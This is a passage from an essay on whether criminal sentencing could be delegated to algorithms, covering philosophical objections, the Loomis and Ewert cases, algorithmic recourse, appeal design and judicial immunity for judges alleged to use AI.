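Critics of full delegation also worry that it would neglect facts that are hard to turn into numbers. Databases record what people did but usually not why. A theft conviction looks the same whether the person took food for a child or electronics to sell. When a decision relies on recorded data, facts that are easy to measure tend to displace others, even if the others matter more.

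This part of their argument has weakened since they presented it in late 2023. A language model can read a probation officer's report or a letter from an employer, so an algorithm no longer has to represent a defendant's life only as numbers. But how much a hungry child excuses a theft is still a moral question, however much text the system can read.

Huq (2020), one of the best-known sceptics about human decisions, accepts this limit. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, he argues that people have no general right to have a human decide their case, but he would not use machines for decisions that involve morally charged judgments or where there is no suitable outcome to predict. His argument therefore applies much better to R in the formula than to D or w.

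### The case for looking only at the results

Volokh (2019) goes further than Huq, arguing in *Chief Justice Robots* that courts should eventually accept an AI judge if its written opinions are good enough, regardless of how it produces them.

His test takes its name from John Henry, the railway worker in an American folk tale who raced a steam drill. A program competes with, say, ten average professionals on ten tasks, and a panel of experts rates the work without knowing which is the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average professional. The test uses that standard because a court that rejects the program will get an average judge, not an ideal one.

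For judging, the experts ask whether each opinion persuades them that its result is correct, not just whether it is well crafted. Volokh imagines two programs. Judge Hal applies the rules of law step by step, while Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and filters them against past cases. Volokh would choose Robby if the experts found its opinions more faithful to the law, even though Robby does not follow rules in the usual sense.

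Volokh compares letting an AI decide cases to promoting a junior lawyer. Partners in a law firm check every draft she writes until they trust her judgment, then make her a partner and stop checking. If human judges kept adopting an AI assistant's draft opinions, a court could likewise let the assistant decide.

Volokh's test offers a practical way around Ryberg's problem, because a panel can choose between two opinions without agreeing on a theory of punishment. But the result depends on who is on the panel. Experts used to long sentences may find them persuasive, and the panel would then approve a program that punishes too harshly. Volokh accepts that evaluators have biases but replies that people choose human judges in the same imperfect way.

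His test is particularly hard to apply to sentence length. An opinion might convince every expert that a burglar should go to prison without convincing any of them that 14 months is right and 12 is wrong.

In a 2022 article that Solove and Matsumi quote, Cass Sunstein argues that algorithms can avoid the mental shortcuts that lead people astray and can eliminate noise, which he defines as "unwanted variability in judgments". At sentencing, less noise would mean smaller differences between judges' sentences. Sunstein accepts that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination, but thinks that a properly constructed one holds great promise for government.

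In *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, Ryberg argues that people who object to disparity because they think punishment should be proportionate to the crime need not want more uniform sentences. A judge may differ from her colleagues because she is right, as some judges were about the crack ratio. Sunstein's argument is strongest when the differences come from factors everyone agrees are irrelevant, such as a judge's tiredness.

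### Individual consideration

In *Loomis*, the defendant complained that COMPAS used statistics about other people's reoffending instead of data about him. Solove and Matsumi quote a similar criticism by the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin, who argues that tools of this kind obscure "the peculiar facts of the case" and the character of the actual defendant. As an objection to full delegation, the argument runs:

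1. The state owes each person it punishes a decision about that person.
2. A risk score describes how a group of people with similar records behaved.
3. A sentence that follows from the score alone is therefore not the decision the state owes.

The second premise is also true of many human judgments. In a footnote, Volokh gives the example of a witness who is the defendant's close friend. People distrust such a witness because of what they know about friends in general. A judge who expects a 45-year-old with a steady job to stay out of trouble is also relying on other people's behaviour. If generalising were wrong in itself, it would also be wrong for judges to predict reoffending.

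A more plausible version requires only that the decision-maker be able to consider any relevant fact. A point system cannot, because it ignores everything outside its list. The magistrate in Harris County who knew that a defendant had missed court while in custody elsewhere could take that into account. A system that read the whole file and questioned the defendant might also be able to consider such facts, so this objection weakens as systems improve.

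Tonry separately objects that sentencing by prediction violates proportionality. This is a reason to keep forecasts out of sentencing, whether a judge or an algorithm would use them.

### Blame

A fine and a tax can cost the same amount, but the fine also says that the person did something wrong. Leiden Law Blog's *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine?* argues that a sentence sends a moral message to the offender, the victim and society. A human judge can deliver it "as one moral agent to another", and an AI judge may never be able to. The objection has three premises:

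1. A criminal sentence blames the offender as well as imposing a hardship.
2. Only someone who can understand wrongdoing and hold a person responsible for it can blame them.
3. An algorithm cannot do this, however accurate it is.

It follows that an algorithm could lock someone up but could not carry out this part of punishment.

Volokh's general reply is that a judge's qualities matter only as a means to good results. He says this of a judge's oath and sense of personal responsibility, and the same reasoning would apply to a judge's ability to blame. If experts find a program's condemnation of a crime fair and persuasive, he would not ask whether anything in the program disapproves of the crime. Someone who thinks blame is part of what a sentence is supposed to deliver will find this reply inadequate. A well-written apology that nobody means has a similar defect.

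Another possible reply is that a legislature has already condemned an act such as burglary by making it a crime, and a machine could simply convey that condemnation. This works for the general statement that burglary is wrong, but less well for the statement that a particular burglar deserves three years rather than one, because the legislature knew nothing about him.

Human sentencing also often falls short of the ideal of a judge sincerely expressing blame. A plea agreement may settle the sentence before the judge speaks, and when sentencing guidelines were binding, some judges imposed terms they thought unjust, so the blame they expressed was not their own. A human judge therefore does not guarantee that the message is sincere, but it does not follow that a sentence without any human judgment would be just as good.

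A court might try to preserve the message that a sentence conveys by letting an algorithm choose the sentence and having a judge announce it. If the judge must announce it even when she disagrees with it, she is in the same position as a judge under binding guidelines. If she can refuse, the decision is partly hers and the court has not fully delegated it.

### Answering for the sentence

A prisoner can reasonably ask why he is in prison and who is responsible if the reasons are bad. Under full delegation, the algorithm might produce reasons, but nobody could hold it responsible for them. The developers could accept responsibility for the design, but they never considered his case. Solove and Matsumi similarly describe the people behind automated decisions as "often invisible and unaccountable". If the state may imprison someone only when a person can answer for that particular sentence,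 full delegation is impermissible.

Volokh has a good answer to the objection that an AI judge might not give reasons for its decisions. Human judges often issue one-line decisions, and the public trusts them because of their character and position. An AI judge would have no such reputation, so people would expect it to explain every decision in full, and defendants might receive more reasons than they do now.

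Volokh acknowledges that the explanation might not describe how the program actually reached its result, but he replies that people often cannot tell why they reached a judgment either, especially about whether to believe a witness. Huq adds that an untrained defendant may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm, and that other software may explain an algorithm's output better than a human reviewer could.

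These replies do not deal with responsibility. A legislature could name an official to answer for the whole system, as the head of a tax agency answers for millions of automated tax bills. The official could explain why the state uses the algorithm and how often it goes wrong. But if someone asked her why one man received twelve years instead of ten, she could only repeat the system's written output. That may be acceptable for a tax bill, because the agency can refund an overcharge with interest, but nobody can give back two years spent in prison.

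Judges have limited accountability for their sentences because higher courts usually defer to them. But unlike an automated system, a judge has considered the case and decided that the sentence is right, and critics can hold her responsible for that decision.

### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, base their objection on democracy. In a criminal trial before a jury, the jurors are ordinary citizens who could one day be defendants themselves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call this role-reversibility. They argue that it makes judgment a form of self-rule, because people who are subject to the law are applying it to each other. Their argument is, in outline:

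1. In a democracy, those who judge must themselves be open to judgment under the same process.
2. An algorithm cannot be a defendant or suffer a punishment.
3. An algorithm should therefore not judge people.

*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023) says, partly as a joke, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. The paper says its argument would hold even if machines became superior "in every utilitarian sense".

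Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that human judges should themselves be open to judgment, a requirement called role-reversibility, but doubts that it applies to machines. He argues that role-reversibility is a means to other ends, which a system of AI judges might achieve in another way. An airline passenger may be glad that the pilot would also die in a crash, because this gives the pilot a reason to be careful, but a reliable autopilot would be safe without that incentive.

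The disagreement is about whether role-reversibility is only a safeguard. If its purpose is to prevent cruelty or carelessness, a legislature could instead cap the algorithm's sentences and test the algorithm for both faults. No safeguard can replace being judged by fellow citizens, however, if that has value in itself. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply does not refute this second view, but it does mean that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson need to explain what is lost once the practical dangers are gone.

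In a 2023 article, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez base one objection on mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. A judge who can imagine herself in the dock may reduce a sentence that the offender fully deserves.

Whether an algorithm can show mercy depends partly on what mercy means. An algorithm could easily shorten the sentences of offenders who are dying. But it would be following a rule, and every offender who met the rule's conditions could demand the reduction. If mercy has to be a free choice by someone who could have punished more, an algorithm cannot show it.

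Huq objects that nobody has a right to mercy, so mercy cannot support a right to a human judge. He also thinks mercy is already becoming rare in criminal justice. His objection is a good reply to a defendant who claims an entitlement, but a legal system could still be worse if it left no room for mercy. A legislature could leave that room without returning every case to a judge, for example by letting a human official reduce the algorithm's sentences afterwards. Huq notes that some mercy of this kind would remain possible.

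### Authority and consent

The state's power to punish needs a justification that the person being punished could accept. Huq quotes the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, who connects the law's "moral claim to the citizen's allegiance" with treating people as equal and responsible citizens who take part in the process. On a strong reading, if a person never gets to address a human decision-maker, the state has managed him rather than judged him, and the sentence lacks authority over him even if it is the right length.

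Huq doubts that American law recognises a defendant's interest in taking part. Most defendants exercise their constitutional right to counsel by having a lawyer speak for them, and those who represent themselves must follow strict formal rules. He also questions whether a human hearing is more dignified than a machine's decision. A defendant may find an impersonal decision easier to bear than listening to a powerful stranger, who may simply dislike him, discuss his failings in public.

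Huq suggests that the wish for a human decision may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", and that future generations may not share it. But he admits that he may have no complete answer to Allan. If someone believes that the state's authority depends on personal participation, examples from current law cannot prove them wrong, because they may object to current law too.

Volokh largely accepts that the public must consent to AI judges. He thinks the American constitution assumes human judges, so AI judges would need an amendment with broad support. Before that, businesses could agree to let an AI settle their disputes in private arbitration, which would give people experience with the technology.

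The comparison with arbitration is weaker for criminal cases because a defendant cannot refuse to be prosecuted, whereas a company can refuse to sign a contract that names an AI arbitrator. An amendment can provide only the consent of the majority. But in most places that is also all that supports human judges, so judged by consent alone, AI judges would be no less legitimate than human judges once voters had approved them and could vote to remove them.

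### What it costs to keep the human

Acting on any of the objections so far would mean worse decisions for some people. Suppose a judge would needlessly detain 300 of 1,000 people and an algorithm would needlessly detain 200, with the same amount of crime. A court that keeps the judge detains 100 extra people for the sake of blame, answerability or self-rule. Those 100 people could fairly ask why they should be detained for such reasons. In a lecture reported in Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), Volokh said he saw little reason to favour judges "proven to produce a worse work product".

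Rejecting machine-led decisions can also harm victims. Huq cites an estimate that using them at the first hearing in domestic violence cases could cut the share of released people who reoffend from 20% to 10%. That is a projection, not an experimental result, but even a much smaller reduction would mean fewer people hurt.

Huq gives an example from outside the courts. Under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine learning tool that found dangerous water pipes and went back to relying on people, who found far fewer.

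Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one that also respects due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his aim as "better machines rather than their substitution with humans". Human review of a machine's decision does not always improve it. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents who appeal against low grades that their children deserved. If human reviewers wrongly raise the grades, the appeals add errors.

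The most serious argument against all these objections is that keeping a human in the decision does harm, but it does not apply equally to every decision. Researchers can estimate how many people a judge detains needlessly, despite the problem of selective labels. They cannot count how many twelve-year sentences should have been ten, because there is no agreed correct sentence to compare them with. The harm is therefore easier to show for decisions about risk than for decisions about what a crime deserves.

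### Three test cases

The objections have very different force depending on what the algorithm decides:

- **A fixed fine.** A camera records a car above the speed limit, and a computer sends the owner a $100 fine. The legislature has set the amount.
- **Early release.** A judge has sentenced a man to four years. The law releases him after three if an algorithm rates him low risk. Otherwise he goes before a parole board, as he would have done without the algorithm.
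- **A long prison term.** An algorithm sentences a woman to twelve years for armed robbery, and no judge considers the case.

| Objection | Fixed fine | Early release | Twelve-year term | Would a better system answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual consideration | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Largely |
| Blame | Weak | Weak | Strong | No |
| Answerability | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Reasons yes, responsibility no |
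| Reversible roles | Applies, but little is at stake | Applies, but a judge set the sentence | Strong | No |
| Authority and consent | Weak | Weak if voters approve | Strong on Allan's view | No |

A computer that issues speeding fines makes no forecast and weighs nothing. The legislature has already decided that everyone who speeds by a given amount pays the same, so individual consideration would add little beyond checking who was driving. The fine expresses little blame, and an official can answer for the system and refund a mistake. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's principle would strictly apply here too, because the computer cannot itself be fined for speeding, but few people would accept fines that are slower and more expensive to issue to satisfy it.

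The case for delegating a decision about risk is strongest for early release. The judge has already expressed blame and set the longest time a prisoner can serve, so the algorithm can only shorten it. If the algorithm overlooks something in the prisoner's favour, the parole board can still consider it. Requiring a human decision would leave low-risk prisoners waiting months for a hearing. The objection that a prisoner deserves to serve the full sentence applies equally to release by a parole board.

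An algorithm that is legally allowed only to shorten custody could still lengthen it in practice. A parole board might become stricter with people because the algorithm had not released them, much as Virginia's judges seem to have done with people above the cutoff. Judges might also impose longer sentences because they expected the algorithm to shorten them. If either happened, the objections from answerability and individual consideration would become much stronger.

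All five objections apply fully to the twelve-year term. The algorithm would have to decide how much punishment the robbery deserves and how much weight to give risk, and even Huq would keep those moral judgments from machines. A better system could consider more of the woman's circumstances and write clearer reasons, but it would still not be a person who blames her, answers for the sentence or could stand trial. Volokh would accept the system if its opinions persuaded the experts, but his test is least reliable here because they have no agreed standard for the number of years.

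Someone who cares only about results can reject the arguments from blame and reversible roles even in this case, but they would still have to show that the algorithm's long sentences are better than a judge's, which Ryberg thinks nobody can yet do. The algorithm's greater accuracy about reoffending is irrelevant to someone who values being judged by another human, because most of a twelve-year sentence for armed robbery reflects a judgment about the crime.

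Ryberg thinks it plausible that governments will come under pressure to automate sentencing for simpler offences first, because this would save time and money. But the stakes in such cases can rise after the first decision. If a driver does not pay a $100 fine and the law allows jail for unpaid fines, the decision to jail him is no longer minor. A court that let a computer issue the fine would need a judge before jailing him.

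## How a sentenced person can challenge an algorithmic decision

A person who thinks an algorithm got his case wrong can dispute its facts, method or reasons before someone who can change the result. For this to have a real chance of success, he needs five things, in this order:

1. Notice that a court or agency used an algorithm.
2. Access to the facts that went into it and the reasons for the result.
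3. A way to correct those facts or answer those reasons.
4. A person with the power to change the result.
5. A remedy before he has served the sentence.

Each step in a challenge depends on the ones before it. A sentenced person who doesn't know that the court used a score will not ask to see it, and one who wins an appeal after release has already served the time.

### Where challenges fail

Defendants usually find out about a risk score because it appears in the presentence report. A judge's own use of AI tools is harder to detect. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* reports on a survey of 112 federal judges, in which more than 60% had used such a tool at least once in their work and about 22% used one daily or weekly. Judges do not disclose all of this use. One judge told Wu that AI prepares his case timelines and sometimes drafts a ruling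 after he has decided. Someone who reads only the ruling can't tell whether AI just drafted it or also made the decision.

Even a higher court may not know whether a judge used AI in a particular case. In February 2026, a federal appeals court commented on a trial judge who had told a newspaper that he used AI in a Texas election case. *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI in Judicial* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports that the appeals court was unsure whether he meant the case it was reviewing.

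Correcting a risk score does not guarantee a better result, because the score may be only one of several reasons for a decision. Justia's *Nevada Supreme Court Opinion Summaries* describes a man in prison for robbery and kidnapping whom Nevada's parole board rated high risk in November 2022. He argued that the rating was wrong, and the board agreed, lowered it to moderate and held a new hearing in April 2023. It then denied parole again and set his next hearing for November 2025 instead of January 2025. The board may have had good reasons unrelated to the score.

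### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis lost his challenge because of the same difficulty. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in his case, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), is the best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing. Prosecutors charged Loomis with five crimes and said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement let the judge consider the other three charges at sentencing.

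The presentence report included COMPAS scores indicating a high risk that Loomis would commit pretrial, general and violent reoffenses. It also contained a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless asked the judge to use the scores in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

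Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the use of COMPAS had violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, in three ways:

- He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but the developer's secrecy prevented him from checking the score.
- He had a right to an individual sentence, but COMPAS describes how groups behave.
- COMPAS took his gender into account.

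### The trade secret

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighs each fact. Loomis compared his position to that of the defendant in *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), whose judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on information that the defence never saw. The U.S. Supreme Court found that this violated Gardner's right to due process.

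The Wisconsin Supreme Court called the comparison imperfect because Loomis and the judge had seen the same COMPAS report. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Loomis could check those answers and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

This reply deals with mistakes in the facts but not in the formula. Suppose Loomis had proved that one of the 12 arrests was another man's. The court could have corrected the number to 11, but neither he nor the judge could have worked out whether his score would fall unless someone with access to the software ran it again. He also could not argue that COMPAS gives arrests too much weight, because he did not know how much weight it gives them. An expert testified for Loomis that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from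 Wisconsin, New York or California.

Secrecy also affected the argument about gender. Loomis said COMPAS might count being male as a risk factor. The state said the software calculated everyone's score in the same way and then compared men with other men. The justices did not settle this, because they thought considering gender made the scores more accurate either way. They also found that Loomis had not proved the judge relied on gender. He had not argued that COMPAS violated the constitutional right to equal protection, so that question remained open.

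Loomis had some evidence against the instrument as a whole. A 2007 study for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A more favourable 2010 study for the same department found that the general risk scale met the conventional 0.70 standard for predictive accuracy but the violence scale did not. Nobody had completed a validation study on people in Wisconsin. The justices said they could not judge the research, and they required warnings instead.

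### The holding and the warnings

The court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the determining factor in deciding whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings:

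- The developer has refused to disclose how COMPAS weighs facts or calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk people, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minorities as high risk.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, and nobody has validated it for Wisconsin. Users must keep monitoring and updating such tools as populations change.
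- Northpointe developed COMPAS to help prison and probation staff with treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings give a defence lawyer some general arguments, although similar warnings did not make people with jury experience any better at predicting reoffending.

The limits are also hard to reconcile. If a score cannot affect whether someone goes to prison, it is unclear how it can help a judge choose between prison and community supervision. The court said a score may inform that choice without determining it. A defendant who wants to show that a judge let the score determine the choice can rely only on the judge's own explanation.

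### Why the judge's freedom mattered

The court accepted that a sentence determined by COMPAS would raise a due process problem, because the defendant might not have received an individualized sentence. It answered that judges remain free to disagree with the score. It cited guidance from Wisconsin's corrections department, which expected staff to disagree with tools such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion.

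Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that a judge may "consider" a score but may not "rely" on it. Daly, in *Artificial Administration in Action*, reads the Loomis ruling as an attempt to let the score inform the judge's moral judgment without replacing it. If Wisconsin made the score binding, the court's main reason for rejecting Loomis's claim that he was denied an individualized sentence would no longer apply.

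But the judge's freedom also made the sentence very hard to overturn. At a later hearing, the trial judge said the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. The justices accepted this, and Loomis's lawyer conceded he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score. Yet judges may not know how much a number influenced them, as the experiment with rigged dice suggests. Nobody can test such a statement by having the judge sentence the same man again without knowing the score.

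Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the instrument's strengths and weaknesses on the record. This would give an appeals court more to examine than a statement that the score made no difference. She also thought the justices did not understand COMPAS well enough. At oral argument they repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. The court had refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe. All seven justices nevertheless agreed on the result (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*, 2016).

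The ruling came in July 2016, about three years after the case began. Even a successful challenge would have come too late to shorten a two-year prison term.

### Ewert v. Canada

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada put more of the burden on the agency that used the scores. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, challenged five tools that Canada's prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The results could affect his security level and his chances of parole, so the case concerned decisions made after sentencing. Ewert argued that nobody had shown that the tools worked for Indigenous people.

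A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is as accurate as possible. By seven votes to two, the court held that this duty covered the tools' results. The service had known for years about concerns that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous people, but had kept using them without finding out whether this was true. Ewert therefore won without proving that his own scores were wrong. The court rejected his constitutional claims because he had not provided enough evidence for them.

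| | *Loomis* | *Ewert* |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Sentencing | Prison and parole |
| Deciding law | Constitutional right to fair procedure | Statutory duty to keep accurate information |
| Response to doubts about the tool | The judge reads warnings and weighs the score | The prison service must investigate |
| Result | Sentence upheld | Declaration that the prison service broke the law |

Ewert's approach is especially useful when a tool's formula is secret, because a prisoner can ask whether an agency has tested the tool on people like him without knowing how it weighs each fact. The approach also suits errors that affect a whole group, because no individual can find such errors in his own file.

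The remedy was weak, however. The court declared that the service had broken the law, but it did not change Ewert's scores, ban the tools he had been complaining about since 2000, or order his release. *Ewert* also does not show that Loomis would have won in Canada, because the two cases rest on different laws and a Canadian sentencing judge does not have the prison service's statutory duty.

### What changes as the algorithm gains autonomy

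In both cases, officials could disagree with the scores. A challenge becomes harder as the algorithm takes over more of the decision:

| What the person needs | Judge decides after seeing a score | Algorithm decides, with a right of appeal | Algorithm decides, with no appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Can come before the hearing | Usually comes with the result | Comes with the result, if at all |
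| Access to reasons | The judge gives her own reasons, even if the formula is secret | A secret formula hides the main reason | A secret formula hides the only reason |
| Correction | The judge can hear any relevant fact | The person must persuade an appeal body to consider it | Only facts that the formula counts can matter |
| Power to change the result | The judge | The appeal body | Nobody in the individual case |
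| Timely remedy | Possible before the sentence starts | Usually after it starts | Only for later cases, if someone changes the formula |

In exchange, fully automated decisions offer speed, equal treatment and lower cost. An arrested person whom Kentucky's rule releases automatically does not wait for a judge. Two people with the same recorded facts get the same result, unlike people who came before different magistrates in Harris County. Courts also save judges' and lawyers' time in cases nobody disputes.

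An autonomous system can make one part of a challenge easier if its formula is public, because a lawyer can rerun the formula without a disputed conviction, as with the federal guidelines. Loomis could not rerun his judge's decision in this way. A public formula with a right of appeal may therefore give a person better access to reasons than a judge who has seen a secret score. This advantage disappears if the formula is secret or nobody has the power to act on the new calculation.

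### Changing the person instead of the decision

Contestation means arguing that a decision is wrong. Algorithmic recourse takes the algorithm as it is and looks for something that the person could change about himself to get a different result. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) developed the idea in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, using examples from lending. In simplified form, they look for the change *a* that solves this problem:

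minimise cost(*a*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = favourable result and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

- *x* is the list of facts about the person.
- *a* is a change to those facts.
- *A*(*x*) is the set of changes that the person can actually make.
- *f* is the algorithm.
- cost(*a*) measures how difficult the change is.

A person has recourse if a change they could feasibly make would flip the model's output. Ustun and colleagues wrote software that finds the easiest such change or proves that none exists. Developers can use it to estimate, before anyone adopts a model, how many people the model would leave without recourse.

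Suppose a risk score labels people high risk at 9 points or more. A 22-year-old man gets 5 points for his age, 3 for two prior convictions and 2 for unemployment, a total of 10. He can't change his age or undo his convictions, so his only recourse is to find work, which would lower his total to 8 and remove the high-risk label.

Suppose the developer drops unemployment from the tool because it correlates with race. The man's total falls to 8, below the old cutoff of 9, without any effort on his part. But fewer people would now reach 9 points, and the developer might lower the cutoff to 8 to keep the high-risk group about the same size. The man would then be classified as high risk again, and the score would no longer include anything he could change.

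A correction that makes a tool fairer between groups can take away an individual's recourse, and tools in actual use involve the same tradeoff. An arrested person can do almost nothing before the hearing to improve his score on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). He could change some of the facts that the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) counts, such as work and housing, but several of these also reflect poverty.

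Recourse cannot replace contestation when a decision rests on wrong facts. Suppose one of the two convictions recorded for the man in the original example belongs to someone else, and a single conviction counts for 1 point. His correct total is then 8, even while he is unemployed. Telling him to find a job would require him to change his circumstances to get a result he should have had from the start.

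Recourse also leaves the formula's priorities in place. The man might argue that unemployment should never lengthen a sentence, because it does not make his crime any worse, but a list of changes that would lower his score does not address that argument.

At sentencing, the person may have little time to change anything. A man in jail awaiting sentence cannot easily start a job, and a job he finds after sentencing does not usually shorten the term. Recourse is more useful for parole, where a prisoner might have years to finish a treatment programme that counts in his favour. Even then, it benefits the public only if the change affects the person's behaviour as well as his score. A man who takes a job for a week to get below the cutoff may be just as likely to reoffend as before.

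### Reviewing every case or only appeals

A legislature that lets an algorithm decide sentences could require a human to review every decision, or only those that people appeal. Suppose that, under the appeal-only rule, the algorithm makes 1,000 decisions that are wrongly harsh. If a fifth of the people wronged appeal and half of those appeals succeed, the appeal body corrects 100 errors and leaves 900.

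A reviewer who checks every case can correct errors that nobody appeals. If she also recognised half of the 1,000 errors, she would correct 500. But if she wrongly changed 5% of the 9,000 correct decisions, she would add 450 errors, so there would be only 50 fewer errors overall.

Some people with correct decisions would appeal too. If a tenth of those 9,000 people appealed and 5% of their appeals wrongly succeeded, the appeal body would add 45 errors. Appeals would still reduce errors by 55 overall, slightly more than reviewing every decision would, and the body would examine 1,100 cases instead of 10,000.

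The result depends heavily on how often a reviewer changes a correct decision to a wrong one. If she did so in only 1% of cases, reviewing every decision would give a net improvement of 410, compared with 91 for appeals. But she may be less careful than that, since most judges' overrides in the bail study made decisions less accurate.

Reviewing only the appealed decisions also allows more time for each case. Reviewing all 10,000 decisions at 20 minutes each takes about 3,300 hours, and a reviewer with 20 minutes may do little more than approve the result. The same total would allow three hours for each of the 1,100 appeals, which is enough to obtain a missing court record or speak to a witness.

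People are more likely to appeal if they have a lawyer, understand the decision and face a sentence long enough for the appeal to finish in time, so those who appeal are not always those who suffered the worst errors. A person with a 60-day jail term may reasonably decide not to appeal. Sentenced people also do not appeal against sentences that are too lenient, so appeals mainly correct sentences that are too harsh unless prosecutors can appeal as well.

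The agency could help more people appeal by sending everyone the facts behind their result and a simple way to dispute them. If three-fifths of the people wronged then appealed instead of one-fifth, the appeal body would correct 300 errors at the same success rate. A court could also review every long prison sentence and leave minor penalties to appeal.

An appeal by one person can help others if the agency looks for the cause of the error. Suppose 60 of 100 successful appeals concern the same mistake in recording dismissed charges. The agency could search for everyone else whose record contains that mistake, recalculate their scores and reopen their cases. Without such a search, the people who never appealed would stay in prison because of an error the agency had already admitted.

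### Suing a judge who allegedly used AI

Another possible remedy is to sue the judge personally. A federal court in Nevada ruled on such a suit in 2026. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer, had sued Mari Parlade, the Nevada judge in his divorce case, claiming that she had left a ruling entirely to AI.

According to Yona, in *No Can Sue*, Parlade denied five of Phillips's motions together as frivolous because they lacked a heading that local rules required. Phillips said the heading was there, but not in capital letters. He took this as proof that software had processed the motions and that nobody had checked the results. The evidence is weak, since a person reading quickly could make the same mistake. But a litigant who isn't told how a judge reached a decision may have only clues like this.

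American judges have absolute immunity from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even if they act wrongly or maliciously. The exceptions are nonjudicial acts and acts in the clear absence of all jurisdiction. Phillips argued that both exceptions applied, because a ruling made without human thought was not a judicial act and a judge had no authority to delegate her whole decision.

In *Phillips v. Parlade*, decided on August 12, 2026, Judge Gloria Navarro rejected both arguments. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* (Berman, 2026) quotes the central passages of her order. To decide whether an act is judicial, courts consider whether it is a normal judicial function, took place in the judge's chambers, concerned a case before the judge, and led to a dispute that arose from dealing with the judge in an official role. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial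 function, the ruling concerned Phillips's pending case, and he did not claim that the events happened outside the judge's chambers. He also cited no authority for his jurisdiction claim. Navarro dismissed the case with prejudice, so he cannot bring the same claim again.

The ruling does not establish that Parlade used AI, and Berman points out that no fact in it supports the allegation. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* notes that the ruling also does not decide whether a judge may lawfully use AI in this way. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling because it comes from a trial-level court.

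Phillips was not an ideal person to test the question. In an *Order to Show Cause* (2025), a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada counted at least ten federal cases that he had brought over alleged misconduct connected with state courts, none of them successful. But Navarro's reasoning did not depend on Phillips's history of lawsuits or on the subject of the case. The test concerns what kind of act the judge performed, not how she reached the decision, so the same reasoning would probably protect a judge who let AI choose a prison sentence.

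Immunity prevents a sentenced person from suing the judge, but the person can still challenge the ruling. Yona says the usual next step is an appeal or a writ, which is an order from a higher court. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that a Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on fake case law. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out invented quotations and other errors. Both judges later blamed their staff's use of AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025).

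A judge can also face discipline, which may deter other judges but does not shorten anyone's sentence. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) describes a California appeals court's reprimand of a trial judge who had signed an order without checking its citations. A San Diego judge told a conference that the decision put judges on notice that they could face discipline for approving AI-generated work unchecked.

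The litigants in these cases could prove the errors by looking up the citations and quotations. A prisoner sentenced to 14 months when 12 would have been right could not prove the error that way. On appeal, he would have to show that the sentence was unlawful or that the judge had misused her discretion. To argue that she had never exercised it, he would first have to find out that software had chosen the length of his sentence.

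## What laws and institutions require of human oversight

Most laws on automated decisions require a person to take part, but few define how much that person has to do. Legislators wrote several of them with lenders and employers in mind, so they do not always fit a criminal court. In October 2026 the main rules stood as follows:

| Rule | Legal force | What it demands of the human | Does it cover sentencing? |
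|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Binding since 2018 | Take part in significant decisions, with exceptions | No |
| EU Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Binding through national laws | Take part, unless a law authorises automation with safeguards | Yes |
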